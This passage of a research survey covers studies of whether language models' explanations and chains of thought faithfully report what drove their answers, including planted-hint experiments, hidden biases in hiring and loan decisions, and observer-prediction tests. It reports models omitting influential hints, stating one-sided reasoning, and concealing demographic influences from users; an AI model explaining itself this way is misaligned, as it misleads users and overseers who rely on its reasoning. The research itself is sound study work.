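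Chen and colleagues extended the method in 2025 to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long chain of thought is no sign that the model has disclosed the hint.

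Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, using 498 exam and graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that option. This happened 10,276 times across the five hints that added text.

Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. It found that 70% did, with rates for individual models ranging from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model uses for each word accounted for little of the difference. Young also used a second method, which searched for telltale keywords and sent only the texts that had none to a panel of three other models.

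| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, by Sonnet's judgement | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A metadata tag lists this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this option from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

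The two methods differ most on the professor's opinion. Nearly every chain of thought mentions it, but Sonnet classified the reasoning as depending on it only about half the time. Presumably many of the texts report the professor's view and then argue for the same option as if on independent grounds. Such a text discloses enough for a reader looking for signs of outside influence, but it could easily mislead one who wants to know what decided the answer.

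Disclosure rates from different studies are hard to compare. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 75%, nearly twice Chen and colleagues' 39%, and Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader standard for acknowledgement and possibly an updated model explain the gap. Each model also answered only once per condition, so some of the switched answers attributed to hints may have been chance. This matters most for weak hints. The reminder of an earlier answer produced only 650 switches in nearly 6,000 runs, so even a small rate of chance switches would make its low disclosure rate look lower than it is.

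Models acknowledged using stolen answers more often than they acknowledged deferring to a professor or to their own supposed past choice. Young cites a similar difference from Cornish and Rogers, who found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 95% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Models may comment on a stolen answer key more often because it is more unusual to find in a question.

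A model can acknowledge a hint in its chain of thought without telling the user. In a rough keyword count, hint-related words appeared in about 87% of the chains of thought but only 29% of the final answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned hints in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. A final answer is usually much shorter than the reasoning behind it and might leave out nearly everything, so these figures don't show suppression, which is how Young describes the gap. Whatever the reason for the omission, a user who sees only the answer won't learn about the hint.

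### Biases nobody planted

A hint about a stolen answer key is unlikely to appear in ordinary use. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked instead for influences already present in realistic decisions about whether to interview a job applicant, approve a loan or admit a student. The paper uses "bias" for any systematic effect on decisions, whether or not it is unfair.

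Their automatic method starts with a language model that reads 30 sample applications and suggests features that might matter, such as gender or a formal writing style. Another model writes two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without it or with its opposite. The model under test decides on both. If the feature has no systematic effect, each version should get the better decision about equally often among the pairs where the decisions differ. The researchers test whether any imbalance is larger than chance would explain, using a stricter threshold when they test more features. They call a bias unverbalized if the tested model cites the feature as a reason in at most 30% of its responses to pairs where its decisions differed.

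Claude Sonnet 4 was given two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one on the grounds that the applicant's debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable problem, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Over 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in 12% of the responses where the decision flipped.

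All seven models had at least one unverbalized bias. In hiring, five favoured women and five favoured applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black Americans, mostly by three to five points. Some models also favoured loan applications that were formal in tone or showed good English. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned the features being tested most often. For one feature related to race, it did so in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1.

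To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to favour certain features and either hide or state the preference. The method caught 85% of the hidden biases and flagged none of the stated ones as hidden. It can only find features that the first model suggests. Rewriting an application may also change more than intended, and the researchers threw out 42% of the suggested features for that reason.

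The effects are small, so they are limited evidence about any one explanation. If gender shifts approvals by four percentage points, most applicants would probably have got the same decision whatever their gender, and an explanation that leaves out gender may be accurate for them. The omission becomes clear only in the pairs where the decision flips, or when someone reads thousands of explanations and finds that none accounts for the pattern.

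### Changing one concept at a time

Arcuschin and colleagues ask whether a model conceals a particular influence. Matton and colleagues, in *Walk the Talk?*, consider all the concepts in the question and compare those the explanation cites with those that influence the model's answer.

Researchers asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited skills, character and age. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations never mentioned gender in either version.

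To do this systematically, they have a language model list the concepts in a question and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They collect 50 responses to each version. The effect of a concept $C$ is the average change in the distribution of answers,

$$\text{CE}(C)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P_i\,\Vert\,P\bigr),$$

where $P$ is the distribution of answers to the original question, $P_1,\dots,P_n$ are the distributions for the $n$ altered versions, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. They compare this with how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two across concepts, which they estimate with a statistical model that pools information from similar questions.

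One medical question describes a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice and insists that she is fat. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect (0.32) on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choice of treatment, but the model's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

On 30 medical questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. On 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, they scored 0.75, 0.56 and 0.62. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, scored best on both sets, contrary to the trend in *Verbosity Tradeoffs*, but the samples are small and the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily. On the bias questions, for example, the range is 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o.

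One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asks which is incompetent. The models nearly always declined to choose, and the two GPT models explained that the situation was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the mention of wealth, both GPT models often picked the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered caution about stereotypes, which they left out of their explanations. This was more common with GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 more often concealed an actual social bias, which many people would consider worse, even though GPT-3.5 scored higher.

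Some concepts depend on each other, so changing one at a time can produce contradictory inputs. Mayne and colleagues report that applying this method to breast cancer records produced medically inconsistent ones. They also argue that it misses interactions between concepts, such as a symptom that matters more in older people.

### Reasons the model names itself

In all these experiments the researcher chooses what to change. Another approach is to ask the model what mattered and then test whether its answer is correct. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, tested three kinds of answer, in which the model lists the words that were important to its decision, blanks out those words, or rewrites the text so that its decision would change.

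Some explanations are easy to check by altering the text and giving it back to the model. Suppose a model calls a film review negative and says that "dreadful" was the reason. Without that word, the model should no longer be able to tell that the review is negative. If the model rewrites the review to be positive, it should then classify its own version as positive.

No kind of explanation was reliably best. When the models classified sentiment, rewritten texts were the most faithful for Llama 2, lists of important words for Mistral, and blanked-out texts for Falcon 40B. Madsen and colleagues concluded that people shouldn't trust self-explanations in general, since their faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the kind of explanation.

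These checks can be gamed in the same way as the insertion test. *Verbosity Tradeoffs* points out that Madsen and colleagues put no limit on how many words a model could list or blank out, so a model could pass by blanking out the entire review. Self-written counterfactuals can likewise be completely new reviews, which flip the decision without showing what was decisive in the old one. The most informative rewrite makes the smallest change that flips the decision, and models are bad at finding it. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mayne and others in which models changed either far more than necessary or too little to alter the answer.

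Still, a counterfactual that passes, such as "You would have got the loan with an income of €30,000", is useful to the applicant even if it doesn't fully explain the decision.

In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) ranked models' explanations with two measures of faithfulness, one of them from Madsen and colleagues, and found that the rankings could differ substantially. Parcalabescu and Frank had reported the same kind of disagreement between tests.

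### Damaging the chain of thought

Researchers can also alter a model's chain of thought while keeping the question the same. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues took reasoning written by Claude models and truncated it, inserted mistakes, paraphrased it, or replaced it with meaningless filler, then had the model answer. If the answer stays the same after a mistake is inserted, the model probably wasn't relying on that step. How much the answers depended on the written reasoning varied widely between tasks.

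These experiments test only causal faithfulness, so a model that can do a sum directly may fail them even if the steps it writes out are accurate.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used a test of this kind to challenge the conclusions people draw from planted hints. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the chains of thought failed to mention it. Replacing each of those chains with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. Even more of those chains counted as faithful for two of the three models under a test that erases individual reasoning steps from a model's weights.

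They argue that hint tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. Any explanation in words has to compress an enormous computation, so it will leave out some of what mattered. If that is the problem, then a model that writes many explanations should mention the hint in some of them. They measured this by sampling repeatedly. Of $n$ samples that follow the hint, suppose $c$ mention it. The chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen samples does so is

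$$\text{faithful@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model reached nearly 0.9 with 16 samples, while the other two stayed below 0.5. When the hint was a metadata tag or a pattern of black squares marking the right answers, extra samples hardly helped.

They are right that omitting the hint doesn't make the rest of a chain of thought false, and that hint tests don't check the rest. But their measure is generous. If only 13 of 100 samples mention the hint, faithful@16 is about 0.91, yet a user who reads one explanation has an 87% chance of not learning about the hint. The experiment also includes only cases where the model switched to the hinted option, so the hint is not a minor detail lost in compression.

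The test with three dots shows that the model used the written reasoning, but not that the reasoning is faithful, since it could still be a one-sided argument for the hinted answer. Zaman and Srivastava's further analysis supports this reading. They separated the part of a hint's effect that passes through the written reasoning from the part that bypasses it. They found that reasoning can carry some of the hint's influence without ever mentioning the hint, so someone checking it for outside influence would see an ordinary argument.

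### When models stop following hints

A hint test can use only the cases in which the hint changes the answer. Mayne and colleagues point out that these cases become rarer as models improve, and call this the vanishing signal problem. A model that can answer a question correctly is less likely to switch to a wrong answer because the hint attributes it to a professor. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

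The difficulty is partly statistical. Suppose a researcher plants hints in 1,000 questions and the model acknowledges 40% of the hints it follows. The margin of error on that figure is about 6 percentage points either way if the model follows 300 hints, but about 30 points if it follows only 10. With a margin that wide, the test can barely distinguish a model that usually acknowledges hints from one that rarely does. Those 10 questions will also be unusual, perhaps because they are exceptionally hard or badly worded, so they are weak evidence of how the model explains its other answers. Tests that insert random words have the same problem, as the 1.4% figure for Qwen 2.5 72B shows.

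The effect of hints has weakened more in some models than in others. In Young's experiment, Qwen3.5-27B answered 85% of the original questions correctly but switched to the hinted option in 45% of runs, the highest rate among the 12 models. The least accurate model, which got 68% right, switched in only 26%. Susceptibility seems to depend on how developers train a model as well as on how much it knows.

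Researchers could plant subtler hints or ask harder questions, but they would have to do so again for each new generation of models. Decisions like those in Arcuschin and colleagues' experiments may remain useful tests for longer. Even a more capable model can't simply know whether to interview a borderline applicant, so a name or a tone of voice is more likely to change its decision.

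## Experiments in which an observer predicts the model

In a simulatability test, an observer reads a model's answer and explanation for one case, then predicts the model's answer to a similar one. These tests use ordinary cases, whereas a hint test works only on models whose answers the hint changes.

An explanation helps an observer predict the model only if it contains information about the model that the observer can use. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, point out that the numbers inside a model are a perfectly faithful account of it, but no person could predict much from them. A patient, on the other hand, may understand every word of an explanation that misreports the model's decision. An explanation therefore needs some faithfulness and some fit to the observer to score well, and researchers can't tell from a bad score which was missing.

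### Precision and generality

Chen and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca, explaining that most people in Morocco are Muslim and that pork isn't a common food there. A reader would expect another "yes" to "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?", but GPT-4 answered "no". The explanation was coherent and factually correct, but it gave readers the wrong idea of how GPT-4 would answer.

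To measure how often this happens, the researchers had language models write ten follow-up questions for each explanation. The original questions came from StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several steps of reasoning from general knowledge. Crowd workers who had passed a qualifying exam judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each follow-up. They could use common sense, so "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies a "yes" to whether pigs can. They set aside follow-ups that the explanation didn't settle, leaving a little under 60% of them.

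Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the model answers as the reader expects:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x'\in C^*}\mathbf{1}\bigl[h(x')=o(x')\bigr],$$

where $C^*$ is the set of remaining questions, $h(x')$ is the expected answer and $o(x')$ is the model's actual answer.

Generality measures how varied those questions are, and equals one minus the average similarity between pairs of them. One way to measure similarity is to divide the number of content words two questions share by the number of different content words across both. "Can penguins fly?" and "Can ostriches fly?" share one content word out of three, so if they were the only follow-ups, the explanation's generality would be 2/3. "Humans do not consume meat" has higher generality than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it has implications for a wider range of questions. Precision and generality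 should be considered together, because an explanation could be precise merely because it applies only to near-copies of the original question. In the experiments, the two measures were almost uncorrelated.

Precision on StrategyQA ranged from 77% to 84%, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. Overall, chains of thought did no better than post-hoc explanations, even though the model conditions its answer on a chain of thought.

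People also rated how plausible each explanation was. The correlation between their ratings and precision was only about 0.02, compared with about 0.38 between one rater and another. This suggests that training models on human approval, as developers often do, won't necessarily produce explanations that help people predict the model.

The 80% precision that Chen and colleagues call low is hard to interpret because they didn't measure how well people would have predicted without the explanations. Random guessing gets about half of yes/no questions right, and someone with general knowledge and a sense of how GPT-4 behaves would do better. If such a person would have reached 80% anyway, the explanations didn't improve their predictions.

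In one of the study's checks, the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. This shows that readers' predictions depend on the explanation and that the measure can detect a very bad one, but it doesn't show how much an ordinary explanation contributes to those predictions.

### Measuring the gain

Mayne and colleagues have each observer predict twice, first without the explanation and then with it. In both conditions the observer sees the original case, the model's answer to it, and the new case. Their measure, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), is

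$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}},$$

where Acc is the share of correct predictions. Suppose observers are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% of the time with them. The gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, so

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{0.79-0.70}{1-0.70}=0.30.$$

The score is the fraction of observers' prediction errors that the explanations remove. If accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, for example, the explanations have removed 30% of the errors and the score is 0.3. A score of 1 means that observers predict perfectly with the explanation, 0 means that it makes no difference, and a negative score means that they do worse with it. The measure becomes unstable when baseline accuracy is very high. If observers are already right 98% of the time, one more correct prediction in a hundred raises the score by 0.5.

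The measured gain also depends on what observers know beforehand. Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model, had the lowest NSG of the 18 models in the study. In a further experiment on the Qwen 3 family, Mayne and colleagues used a baseline in which observers saw only the new case, without the model's answer to the original one. Against this baseline, Qwen 3 0.6B had the largest gain in its family. It nearly always gives the same answer, so observers who have seen one answer can usually predict the next.

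### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs

Mayne and colleagues took their cases from seven public datasets. Six cover heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving a company, income, and responses to bank marketing. For these, each pair consists of two records that differ in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. Because both records come from the dataset, the changes are realistic. The seventh, Moral Machines, consists of dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit. The researchers drew 1,000 pairs from each dataset.

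Five language models served as observers, predicting the behavior of 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. On average, explanations from each of the 18 models improved the observers' accuracy, with gains ranging from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which corresponds to an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%. Gemma 3 4B, a fairly small model, had the highest NSG. GPT-5.2 scored 34.7% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28.4%. Larger Qwen models did better than smaller ones, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size.

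The differences between datasets were larger. Averaged over all models, NSG was 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from every Gemma 3 model and the two smallest Qwen models made the observers less accurate, with an NSG of −30% for Gemma 3 12B. A model's good overall score is therefore weak evidence that its explanations can be trusted on a particular kind of question.

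Some errors are unavoidable because models answer partly at random. If a model answers "yes" to the same question eight times out of ten, even an observer who knows this will be wrong twice. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly to work out the highest NSG such an observer could reach, which was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual scores were 35.6% and 34.9%. Randomness accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and a seventh of Gemma's. A fully faithful explanation would also mention that the model's answer could vary, but the researchers never saw one that did.

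### Would any explanation have helped?

Without explanations, the observers predicted too often that the model would change its answer. In pairs where the model gave the same answer twice, they wrongly predicted a different second answer 17–39% of the time, depending on the observer. Explanations reduced this to 12–20%. The explanations may have helped by naming the decisive features, which let observers see that the changed features mattered less. But any text defending the original answer might also have persuaded observers that the model would give it again.

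Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The substitutes provided about 90% of the benefit. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. Across the five families, the models' own explanations had an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points.

The advantage is small but statistically reliable, and one example shows how it can arise. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasized the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet 4.5 cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. In the second case, the employee had more education and had been there longer, and the two models gave different answers. All five observers predicted each model's answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly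 from the other model's.

Mayne and colleagues interpret the advantage as evidence of privileged access. A private chain of thought can't fully explain it, because the Gemma 3 models don't produce one and still had an advantage of 1.7 points. In an online summary of the study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues also offer a simpler possibility, that models learned facts about their own behavior during training. A model that has learned it tends to weigh job tenure heavily could mention tenure without examining how it reached a particular answer. Other tests of privileged access have had mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found no evidence of it in two small models trained to predict their own behavior.

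The other 90% of the benefit is still useful. A loan applicant who wants to know what would change a decision may not care whether the explanation draws on the model's self-knowledge or on common sense about lending. But because most of the benefit doesn't depend on self-knowledge, a high NSG is weak evidence that a model's explanations draw on it.

### Explanations that mislead every observer

In one of the moral dilemmas, a vehicle would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Its explanations never mentioned gender. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

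Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. The rate of highly misleading explanations was 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B and between about 6% and 9% for most of the larger models, including 7.7% for GPT-5.2. These figures probably overstate how often explanations cause the wrong predictions, because the definition includes cases where all five observers would have been wrong without the explanation, and some of the models' answers may have been due to chance.

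In the dilemma, gender may have been a feature that models have learned not to talk about. In the income data, however, misleading explanations were no more likely when race, sex or age changed, but were more likely when education or occupation did. In the breast cancer data, they were 1.83 times as likely when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. The researchers conclude that the main cause is models' difficulty in describing how they use relevant features, rather than concealment of social bias. Like the rest of the study, this finding comes from settings where the models had no obvious incentive to mislead.

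### People make the predictions

All the observers in that study were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used 28 students as well as language models. The students saw a StrategyQA question and GPT-4's answer, which the experimenters attributed to a "robot", and predicted the robot's answer to a follow-up question. They then repeated the task with GPT-4's explanation also shown. The experimenters stressed that the students should guess the robot's answer even if they thought it was wrong.

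The students' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale after they saw the explanation, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 700 predictions in each condition, that is about 15 more correct predictions, few enough that chance could explain the difference. The students always saw the explanation on their second attempt, and no comparison group tried twice without one, so some of the change may come from having more time to think.

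The results varied with the type of follow-up question. Language models wrote three of the seven sets of questions freely. The other four sets used particular kinds of edit, which Hong and Roth based on Grice's maxims of conversation.

| Follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written freely by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written freely by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
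| Written freely by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Changes an assumption (France has a president instead of a king) | 36% | 40% |
| Adds background facts (the possible pet is a large wild tiger) | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term ("car" becomes "sports car") | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a word of degree ("all birds" becomes "some birds") | 82% | 84% |

Each row is based on 100 predictions per condition, so the differences between the gains are not reliable. The differences in difficulty are much clearer. When the follow-up changed an assumption, students did worse than a coin toss, and the explanation often didn't address the change.

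Students did best when the explanation contained a criterion they could apply to the new question, and their comments suggest that this is why explanations sometimes helped. For example, one explanation mentioned an American programme that gives free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, and a student inferred from it that few pupils are guaranteed lunch at school. Other explanations were persuasive but irrelevant to the new question, and some students who had guessed correctly changed to a wrong answer after reading one. This is worrying because the students' confidence also jumped, and a reader who is much surer but barely more accurate may be worse off than before.

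Hong and Roth also used two language models as observers. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average for the weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and by about 15 for the stronger one, GPT-4.1. The stronger model could already predict more of the answers without explanations. When the follow-up added background facts, for example, it was right 63% of the time on its own, compared with 41% for the weaker model.

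The type of edit that showed the largest gains also depended on the observer. Replacing a key term often showed the largest gains with the weaker observer model, while changing a word of degree was among the most dependable edits with the stronger one. A researcher could therefore make the same explanations look more or less useful by choosing different follow-ups.

These gains are far larger than the students' 2 points, partly because the scoring differed. The students had to guess, while the models could decline, and Hong and Roth counted every refusal as an error. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions that GPT-4 wrote. It guessed on 57% of the questions without explanations and on 91% with GPT-4's chains of thought, and its accuracy over all questions rose from 48% to 81%. Among the questions on which it guessed, accuracy rose only from 84% to 88%.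 If it had tossed a coin instead of declining, its overall accuracy would have risen from about 69% to 85%. That 16-point gain is still substantial, but it is about half the reported one.

Explanations generally made these models less likely to assume that GPT-4 would repeat its first answer. In Mayne and colleagues' study, explanations corrected the opposite tendency. Since explanations reduced both kinds of error, they probably do more than push observers towards the answer being defended.

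### Quoted evidence and written reasoning

Besides asking a model to explain its own answer, a researcher can compute a feature attribution and put the result into a sentence. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared the two approaches on 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. Some questions had no answer in the passage, and the model was supposed to recognize this.

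The attribution method changes parts of the passage and measures how the probability of the model's answer changes. The highest-ranked parts then go into a fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The observer, GPT-5 mini, tried to predict the exact wording of each model's next answer. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
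|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| That sentence and its most influential word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten fluently by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word alone | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

An isolated word did not help, and making the attribution more fluent removed most of its benefit. The choice of sentence also mattered, since a randomly chosen one produced a gain of only 4.5 points for Llama.

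However, the ranking may not reflect how well each explanation describes the model. The observer's prompts included the two questions, the first answer and the explanation, but apparently not the Wikipedia passage. An explanation that quoted or summarized the passage could therefore help by supplying missing facts. In one case, the observer first guessed that the model would date the founding of the "Office of Eastern Medicine" to 1890. After learning from a chain of thought that the passage mentions only an Office of *Western* Medicine, it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

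Two other findings support this interpretation. Llama's chains of thought also improved the observer's predictions of the other two models, by an average of 18.2 points compared with 24.0 for Llama itself. And in Mayne and colleagues' study, where observers had the complete record, the short explanations that Qwen 3 models wrote for users helped observers more than the models' chains of thought did. Length may have contributed to that difference, since those chains averaged 722 words and the explanations 135. In Hong and Roth's experiment, the chains of thought averaged only 31 to 36 words.

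The advantage of quoted sentences also depends on the observer. With DeepSeek-R1 instead of GPT-5 mini as the observer, the gain from Llama's most influential sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9, while the gain from its chains of thought remained large at 17.9.

Karvonen and colleagues tested descriptions drawn from the model's internals. They began with odd behavior in real conversations. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, usually misstated the range of numbers a short piece of code could produce. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts when the parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". An observer, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and judged whether a proposed edit would change the behavior.

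Three tools that read the model's internal activity, including one that describes it in ordinary language, did not improve the observer's judgements. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, but almost never the connection between them. The ordinary-language tool's output included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. A description can be accurate about a model's internal activity without helping an observer predict what would change the model's answer.

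### Useful but insufficient

An explanation can improve predictions while leaving out much of what determined the answer. Researchers call an explanation sufficient if it contains enough information to account for the model's output. For explanations that highlight parts of the input, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the standard definition, which comes from DeYoung and colleagues:

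$$\text{SUFF}=s(x)-s(x^R).$$

Here $s(x)$ is the score the model gives its original answer on the full input, and $s(x^R)$ is the score it gives that same answer when only the highlighted parts remain. If a model gives "heart disease" a probability of 0.90 from the full record and 0.85 from the patient's age alone, the difference is 0.05. Lower is better, so age is nearly sufficient.

The result depends on how the researcher changes the input. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) tests the three features that models cite as most important, using eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. It measures both sufficiency and necessity, meaning whether the answer changes when a cited feature does. Stronger changes to a feature produced higher necessity scores, so a score can be interpreted only in relation to the change used to produce it.

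Free text adds a further difficulty, because "your age tipped the result" is not a part of the patient's record that a researcher can keep while deleting the rest. The researcher has to ask which other patients the explanation would apply to. In *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) extend the idea of sufficiency to any kind of explanation and prove that an explanation's sufficiency can change with the input distribution (the possible inputs and how likely each one is).

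Suppose a model predicts heart disease exactly when a patient is over 60 and has an abnormal heart trace, and it explains one such prediction by writing "the patient is over 60". In a specialist clinic where 95% of patients over 60 have abnormal traces, this explanation nearly settles the model's answer, leaving about 0.29 bits of uncertainty. In a general practice where only half do, the same explanation from the same model leaves one bit, as much uncertainty as a coin toss.

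Nguyen and colleagues have the model write alternative inputs that fit its own explanation. Their measure, SCSuff, evaluates whether the explanation is sufficient given these inputs. The results agreed with those of targeted edits where both methods applied. Explanations were generally insufficient, and their sufficiency was only weakly related to the model's size and accuracy.

This is compatible with Mayne and colleagues' positive results, because their observers had an easier task. They could see the whole second record, and in six of the seven datasets it differed from the first in only one or two features. Someone told that "the patient is over 60" will correctly expect a "no" for an otherwise identical man of 45, even without knowing that the heart trace matters too. In a test of sufficiency, everything the explanation doesn't mention can vary. Mayne and colleagues also found that NSG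 fell as the two records became less alike. NSG is positive for any improvement on the baseline, so an explanation with an NSG of 30% still leaves 70% of the baseline's errors.

SCSuff is also limited because the inputs a reader imagines may differ from the model's. A cardiologist who reads that the patient is over 60 may have a good idea of what that patient's trace looks like, while the patient has none. The same sentence could therefore be nearly sufficient for the cardiologist but give the patient very little information.

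### Can model observers stand in for people?

Researchers use language models as observers because collecting thousands of human predictions is expensive. Chen and colleagues checked whether models could stand in for people using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. On StrategyQA, agreement with people was 0.49 for GPT-4 and 0.34 for GPT-3.5, while people's agreement with each other was 0.50.

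On a second task, predicting which of two replies to an online post a model would choose, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with each other. But agreement between people was only 0.27, so this is not a strong result.

Hong and Roth found a weaker match. Their model observers agreed with the students' yes/no predictions about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The studies may differ because their tasks did. Chen and colleagues' crowd workers had trained to judge only what an explanation logically implies. The students predicted what a "robot" would answer and could use any cues they liked, which is closer to how people ordinarily read explanations.

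Mayne and colleagues used five models as observers, and no humans. These observers largely agreed on which of the 18 models studied gave more helpful explanations. Their agreement supports comparisons between the 18 models, but it doesn't show that people would benefit from the explanations as much as the observers did.

Choosing a model observer also means choosing how much the reader already knows. In Mayne and colleagues' study, explanations removed about a third of the three weaker observers' errors but less than a quarter of the two stronger observers' errors. Karvonen and colleagues found a sharper contrast after training models to explain their own behavior. The explanations included confident, specific predictions that were often wrong, which misled strong observers. Weak observers still benefited, because their own predictions were already poor.

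Model observers are therefore better for measuring how much predictive information an explanation contains than for measuring what a person will get from it. They can process a 700-word chain of thought that a patient would not finish, and their accuracy scores don't show the kind of misplaced confidence the students developed. The students are also an imperfect guide to other readers, because most of them used language models frequently. They all knew that their task was to predict the model, whereas a patient or loan applicant usually reads an explanation to decide what to do next.

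## Comparing explanations with a known or measured cause

An explanation can help people predict a model's behavior without correctly describing how the model reached its answer. To check the description, researchers need to know what caused the answer. They have done this by training a decision rule into a model or by measuring what happens inside it.

### Planting a decision rule

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, taught GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth was shopping for a condo, for instance, and Thor for a refrigerator. The options always differed on five attributes, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100. The character picks whichever option has the higher total

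$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,o_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on an attribute and $o_i$ is the option's rescaled value for it.

Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for natural light and −40 for floor area, and two condos differ only in these two attributes. The first scores 0.9 for light and 0.8 for area, which gives it 72 − 32 = 40 points. The second scores 0.5 and 0.1, which gives it 40 − 4 = 36. Macbeth chooses the first, although he would prefer a smaller floor area.

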